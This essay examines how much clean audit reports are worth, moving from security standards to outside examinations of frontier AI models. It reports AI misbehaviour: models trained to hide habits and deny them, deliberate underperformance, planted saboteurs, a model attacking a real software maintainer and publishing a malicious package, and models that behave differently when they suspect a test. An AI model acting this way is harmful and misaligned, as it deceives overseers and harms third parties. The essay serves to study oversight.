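Even a scanner that found every violation of a standard would miss problems the standard didn't cover. For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers audited three American standards line by line, with at least three people reading each one. They looked for what could go wrong at an organisation that did exactly what the standard required and nothing more. They found 148 problems and asked four experts to assess 49 of them, giving priority to the most serious. A problem is "confirmed" if an expert had seen it in practice.

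| Standard | Problems | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS 3.2) | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

PCI DSS let a company pass with no security outside the part of its network that handled card data, although thieves can work their way in from neighbouring parts. Under two of its rules, assessors had to make extra checks only if the company had installed a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing it. The electricity standard did not require operators to test software updates before installing them on live equipment. An update had caused a nuclear power plant to shut down in March 2008.

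These are informed judgements about documents, and they do not show how often attackers exploit the gaps. The expert on the electricity standard, who had helped write it, pointed out that companion standards cover some of the problems. Many organisations also do more than they have to, and Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied the measures they add to fill such gaps in *Above and Beyond*. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, and an auditor who works that way will not notice what the list omits.

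None of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting a weakness. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and got only automated replies. The card industry was more responsive, and the researchers heard that a draft of version 4 already included their recommendation to protect the whole network.

### Hidden behaviour in AI models

Planted flaws can also test examiners who have to search without a checklist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit the habit when asked. The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

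The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which gave the model many different text openings to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the habit into the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

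Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but did not recognise it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that reads a model's internal activity picked up signals about the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These miss rates could be too high or too low for a real audit. Haiku 4.5 is a small and now dated model, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. But it knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted habits may be easier to detect than ones that develop by themselves. Every model had a hidden habit, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms. False alarms can be a serious problem for human experts too. In a blind test described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025),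 human experts strongly suspected all three honest models of deliberately underperforming and largely trusted one model that was doing so.

### From chimneys to security chips

A second engineer can check a pollution reading by repeating a known procedure. In Gujarat, the main problem was that auditors skipped the procedure or changed the result. Parts of a security evaluation are similar, such as running the prescribed tests or recording that a vendor refused to supply a diagram. Better incentives would probably make evaluators do that work more honestly too, though no one knows by how much.

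Repeat checks, bonuses for agreement and planted flaws would help less with attacks that nobody has published. A second laboratory re-checking Infineon's chips before EUCLEAK was published would very likely have agreed with the first, and a bonus for agreement would have rewarded both for missing the flaw. Planted flaws can test skill as well as honesty, but whoever plants a flaw has to know about it. Even a laboratory that finds all of them may therefore miss a new kind of attack.

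The scanners' miss rates are a poor guide to how much laboratories miss, because an automated scan takes a few hours and a laboratory evaluation takes experts months. Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for laboratories, because they need time to learn a complicated product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

None of these experiments varied who paid a skilled security laboratory while keeping the flaws the same. A certification scheme could do this by slipping products with planted flaws into its laboratories' normal work and paying for half of the evaluations from a central fund. Anthropic has tested its own audits in a similar way, using a blind test with three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company. But Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so a scheme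 could afford far fewer of them than the 473 industrial plants in the Gujarat experiment, and could detect only a large effect.

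## Outside examinations of AI models

A trial of that kind needs accredited laboratories working to a common standard. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have neither. Instead, a few outside groups examine a model or a company on terms the company has agreed to, then publish a report. People call these examinations audits, but they are of three different kinds.

The most familiar kind of examination is a test in which outsiders give the model tasks, or try to provoke it into misbehaving, and record what it does. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models. For GPT-5, they looked at deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other risks. *Scheming research*, from Apollo Research, a group that specialises in deceptive AI, lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage and for "scheming", in which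 a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Other examiners review a document the developer wrote, such as a report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and judge whether the evidence supports the document's claims. When the non-profit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed such a report by Anthropic, the company provided unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

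An examiner can also review how an organisation trains, guards, monitors and uses its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot of this kind with four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a new model.

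A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A company with a well-behaved model may have monitoring that would miss a badly behaved one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Some of the worst failures could happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo's example is a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The incident arose too early in development for any test of a final version to have caught it.

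### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Like the levels in the Common Criteria, its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade the examination, not the safety of what the auditors examined.

| Level | What the auditor sees and relies on | What the auditor may conclude | Status in January 2026 |
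|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access; relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; relies less on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions | A judgement of the whole company, short of ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
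| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

In January 2026, no auditor could rule out that a frontier AI company was deceiving it in an important way. Brundage and colleagues think auditors will need new technical methods as well as more access to rule this out.

Several of their other proposals address failures familiar from security certification. Auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse automatically when those conditions change, since an accurate finding can become misleading within days. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

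Some of the proposal's many contributors have an interest in its adoption. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing, and of UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's fire-testing laboratory. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. It is less of a reason to doubt their assessment of current practice, because they were rating their own work and gave it the lowest level.

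### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Access has improved since January. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though evaluators other than METR see less and have narrower rights to publish.

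OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Three of the arrangements at the two companies compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
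| What the company may keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the examiner may disclose about the limits | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

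Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what the six will investigate, including whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for successful work) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's specialists, by contrast, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

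Under one of OpenAI's conditions, which has no counterpart in the certification schemes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report, but it may also keep out statements by employees who contradict the official account. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

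Critics complain mainly about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

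On the AAL scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1 because it combines wide access with questions about the whole company. Transluce's pilot is nearer the bottom of the scale. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Payment works differently here than in most of the certification schemes. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers computing, equipment and office space. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can work without a fee because donors support it. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator funded by donations has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report, but it could lose its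 access, because the company decides whether to invite it back.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit access, since each outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### What governments require

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies' boards have reviews due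 in January. The companies will therefore have hired auditors up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

The agreement implements an accord the companies signed in September, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. Brundage and colleagues found that access to private information normally depends on a contract between the company and the evaluator, whose terms the public rarely sees, and a deadline for hiring an auditor does not change that.

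The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and document the results, but it lets them do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. The Act also gives the European Commission a power similar to California's voting-machine review. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts of its own choosing, and to demand access, including to source code.

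California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outsiders took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside assessors can comply by reporting that. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe the kind of information removed and explain why, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, without compulsory outside audits. Neither law specifies what an auditor may see or publish, or who pays.

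### What METR found

METR usually reports problems. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These exercises are the nearest equivalent in AI to the red teams that attacked California's voting machines.

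METR's reviews of Anthropic's written claims are more mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but should have analysed some of it further. In May METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

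The terms of such reviews can be strict. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because the researchers disclosed it. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

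The most important disagreement so far is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the internal version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the internal version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

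METR also made its own estimate from data inside the company, over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

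In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's policy. The numbers in the public report were defensible, but an outsider who read only that version could not have known how close the company thought it was to a factor of two.

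Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A Common Criteria laboratory's technical report is also secret, but a government body reads it before issuing the certificate, whereas nobody outside METR and Anthropic has that role here.

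### A test that reached a real target

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

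The institute then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the institute asked about such an attack separately, the model's answers often described attacking as harmful. An examiner who only asked questions could therefore have written a reassuring report about a model that carried out attacks in the scenario.

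Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. In the second case, the result would be as unrepresentative as a laboratory's test of a sample that the vendor had specially hardened. The attack rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

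This problem has already led Apollo Research to decline to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the technical document Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. Apollo had seen nothing egregious in its preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think the results were good evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A smartcard chip behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a wallet, so the Common Criteria do not prepare examiners for this problem. Apollo was right to decline, because readers would have taken a clean report based on the same tests as reassurance.

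### Audits of hiring software

Reassuring reports are easier to find for simpler AI products. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants, often from recorded video interviews. Critics had called its facial analysis unscientific and possibly biased, so the company hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

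Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit, replied in *Fast Company* that it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had examined one use of the software, assessing early-career candidates. It had not examined facial analysis, which HireVue said at the same time that it was dropping, or predictions of employee performance. Any problems with those features were outside the audit's scope, so readers could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the announcement even if the audit was accurate.

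Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

The central calculation is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

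0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit rule. The law also does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

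Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or has ignored it.

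In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all of those were real violations, the department had missed about 94% of them. As in Gujarat, the missed cases were found only when someone repeated the original review. The department had also relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

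### A clean report that later failed

Outside examiners found no serious problem in Infineon's chips, but somebody later discovered a serious flaw within the scope of their report. There is no documented case of this happening with a frontier model.

The nearest case is a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. In August 2026 the company disclosed the gap, which had lasted eleven months and which it had not previously noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of that name, describes how the discovery led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. A flaw can evidently last for most of a year at a company that outsiders examine often, but no outside evaluator is known to have checked and passed this safeguard during those months.

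The lack of a documented failure is weak evidence that the examinations work. Few reports have given a clean result that a later failure could contradict, because METR usually finds something to criticise and Apollo has withheld a verdict when its tests were uninformative. The examinations are also recent. Infineon's weak keys went undetected for at least five years after some of the affected products were certified, while OpenAI's embedded assessors signed their agreements only in November 2026. Redactions also make a failure harder to recognise, because an outsider who finds a flaw may not be able to tell whether the examiners looked at the part that contained it.

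## How much a clean AI audit report should count

A clean report is evidence that a model has no serious flaw, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the audit misses one. Call the chance of a serious flaw before the audit p, and the chance that the audit misses it m. If a sound model always gets a clean report, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose auditors examine 100 models, 30 of which have a serious flaw. If they miss 20% of the flawed models, they pass 6 of them along with the 70 sound ones, so 6 of the 76 clean reports, or 8%, are wrong. If they miss 80%, 24 of the 94 clean reports, or 26%, are wrong. Readers learn very little from a clean report in the second case, because it lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 30% to 26%.

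| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean report, miss rate 20% | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 30% | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| 60% | 23% | 43% | 55% |

Nobody knows how likely a frontier model is to have the problems an audit looks for before the audit is done, so two careful readers can draw different conclusions from the same report. Auditors could measure how often they miss such problems, but they rarely state the rate.

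How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard rule from decision theory. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a developer should release only when the odds of a flaw are 1 to 100 or lower. If the chance of a flaw was 30% before the audit, a clean result lowers the odds that far only if the audit's miss rate is below about 2.3%. In AuditBench, the experiment with hidden habits, the AI auditor missed 42% of them even with its best tool.

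The formula also assumes that auditors never raise a false alarm. If an audit catches 90% of flawed models but also finds fault with 10% of sound ones, a clean report reduces the chance of a flaw from 30% to 5%. If it finds fault with 85% of sound models, a clean report reduces the chance only to 22%. A clean report from a harsh auditor is therefore stronger evidence only if the auditor finds fault with flawed models much more often than with sound ones.

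### Rare misbehaviour

Anyone can calculate the miss rate for the simplest kind of test, in which an auditor sends the model a fixed list of prompts. If the model misbehaves on a fraction h of such prompts, the chance that it misbehaves on none of n independent prompts is (1 − h)^n. The middle column below gives Kaur's figures for a list of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, and the last column applies the formula with a starting chance of 30%.

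| A flawed model misbehaves on | Chance that 520 prompts miss it | Chance of the flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 30% |

A clean result almost rules out the first kind of model but is almost no evidence against the last two. Yet a model that misbehaved on 1 in 10,000 such requests would do so about 100 times a day if it handled a million of them daily. An auditor would need almost 30,000 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no misbehavior from that model below 5%.

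Real lists of prompts also provide less evidence than their length suggests, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that even modest overlap could make 520 prompts equivalent to only about 150 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, has run only one trial. But one skilled attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if the expert nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones.

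### The five failures in AI models

An audit will miss any dangerous use that it doesn't test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet access. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that both lacked a solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. This is not a case of a clean outside report that later failed, because the audit was Anthropic's own and the company had reported milder forms of the behaviour.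 But an outside auditor with a similar list of scenarios would probably have had the same gap.

A specification can also leave out important risks. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rests on the premise that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the stealth requirement with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents show that one change can do great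 damage without any scheming if ordinary checks let it through, and a model could be able to make such a change even if it failed every test of stealth.

Even when the auditor tests for the right behaviour, the model may not show it, or the auditor may overlook it. The second problem occurred in Anthropic's blind test of its own audits, which used three models trained to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated auditor working alone flagged only one of the three. All three clearly committed sabotage in its test conversations, but the auditor lost the evidence against the other two when it summarised and averaged about 2,100 conversations. A human who read the most suspicious conversations identified all three.

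Later changes are a bigger problem for AI than for chips. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and still sell it under the same name. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case add that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold, such as awareness of its situation. So a finding that a model is too weak to do harm will go out of date even if it was correct.

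If a developer refuses an auditor essential information, a favourable verdict from that auditor is equivalent to certifying without the evidence. An honest auditor can report only that the question is open, but somebody may leave this out of the summary or approve the model anyway, as FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High. Auditors also have trouble checking the information they do receive. For example, all the non-public evidence for METR's 2025 review of Anthropic came from Anthropic.

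### Where AI differs from certified products

Common Criteria testers check a product against a list of claims, such as the encryption methods a firewall supports. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no such list. Its behaviour is learned, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. It is unclear what a requirement for such a component should claim. An AI auditor therefore has to search for flaws as a vulnerability analyst does, without the routine tests that make up most of an ordinary evaluation.

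Audit results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, because this can make it behave better or worse. *SayDo* (2026) studied AI models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. A clean result from a model that suspects a test may therefore be too favourable. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that its actions will have no consequences. When Anthropic rebuilt its incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. An auditor cannot correct for this just by adding a safety margin,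 because the direction of the error is unknown.

More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified simulations of ordinary use as tests at most 2.6 times as often as it did real use, a much smaller gap than with traditional tests. Realism may have a drawback, though. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one method of refining automated audits made them more realistic but was less effective at drawing out worrying behaviour than an alternative that used the same computing power.

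In other ways, AI systems are easier to audit. An AI auditor can restart a model at any point in a recorded conversation, change one piece of evidence and run it again, whereas a card-security assessor cannot go back and test what a company's staff would have done if an alarm had been clearer. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 in this way and found that stronger hints that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AI auditors can also check very large numbers of records. Anthropic searched 481 million records of model activity for similar incidents, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out.

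Auditors can sometimes also look inside a model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering internal activity raised an AI auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the auditor slightly worse. Access to a model's internals is valuable, but auditors currently learn much less from it than a skilled reader learns from a chip's source code.

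### Which remedies carry over

The most useful remedy is to plant flaws and measure how often auditors miss them, since the value of a clean report depends on the miss rate. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. Small trials leave a lot of doubt. The human auditor in Anthropic's blind test caught all three saboteurs and rated both harmless models less than 50% likely to be saboteurs. But an auditor who misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 20%, an auditor would have to catch 14 out of 14. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test also made no attempt to hide, so even a perfect score would not show that the auditor could catch one that did.

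An auditor can publish what was tested, how many times and what the developer refused to provide, without new research. Kaur suggests replacing "no harmful outputs" with the claim that the numbers support. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the auditor can claim 95% confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 174 prompts of the same kind. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful responses and trials. Some evaluators already word their findings narrowly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports "no confirmed instances of research sabotage" by four models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It also reports that two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work, so the finding does not mean that all four were good assistants.

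Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor removes only one source of pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, for overlooking pending job offers and past consulting work. He also argues that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. A central fund would leave that fear in place unless someone other than the developer also chose the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but no established body audits the auditors yet.

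An audit need not be repeated in full after every update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends repeating only the parts whose assumptions have changed. If the model itself has changed materially, these always include claims about its answers. New instructions, a new type of request or a different review procedure would each require repeating other parts. Brundage and colleagues would combine this with continuous automated checks and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Auditors would then need developers to report every relevant change, or enough access to notice it themselves.

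A second clean audit counts for more if it uses different methods from the first, because the two are then less likely to miss the same flaws. Suppose that the chance of a serious flaw is 30% before any audit, and that each audit misses half of all such flaws. One clean report reduces the chance to 18%. A second reduces it to 10% if the two audits' misses are independent, but leaves it at 18% if the second team misses everything the first team missed, as laboratories may have done with Infineon's chips. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after replaying the conversations and studying the model's internal activity. One of its automated monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning was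 persuasive, so a second audit that relied on the same reasoning might have added little.

A second team can be useful even with little access. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, mostly using public documents. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and they found no definition of "severe harm". *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors missed 74% of planted flaws, but that combining two audits caught more.

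Holding auditors liable has worked badly for card-security audits, where contracts often limit what an assessor can lose. It would be even harder to do for AI, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor owns. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also suggest that governments buy only from AI companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to insist on strict audits, because their own money would be at stake, as it was when William Merrill tested fire doors for them.

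### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

By the formula, a clean report never raises the probability of a flaw, however weak the audit. It can still lead to worse decisions if people overestimate the audit's reliability. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 models are flawed. Suppose a buyer refuses any model with more than a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Without audits, each model has a 30% chance, so the buyer uses none of them. Now suppose auditors miss 80% of flaws but the buyer believes they miss 20%. The buyer puts the risk after a clean report at 8% and accepts all 94 models with clean reports, 24 of which are flawed.

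A less cautious buyer who would have used all 100 models without an audit still benefits somewhat from the same weak audits, because they screen out six flawed models. The argument about false reassurance therefore depends on how careful people would be without the audit.

Sceptics expect the reassurance from a clean report to do more harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which would cause audits to miss a growing share of problems without anybody noticing.

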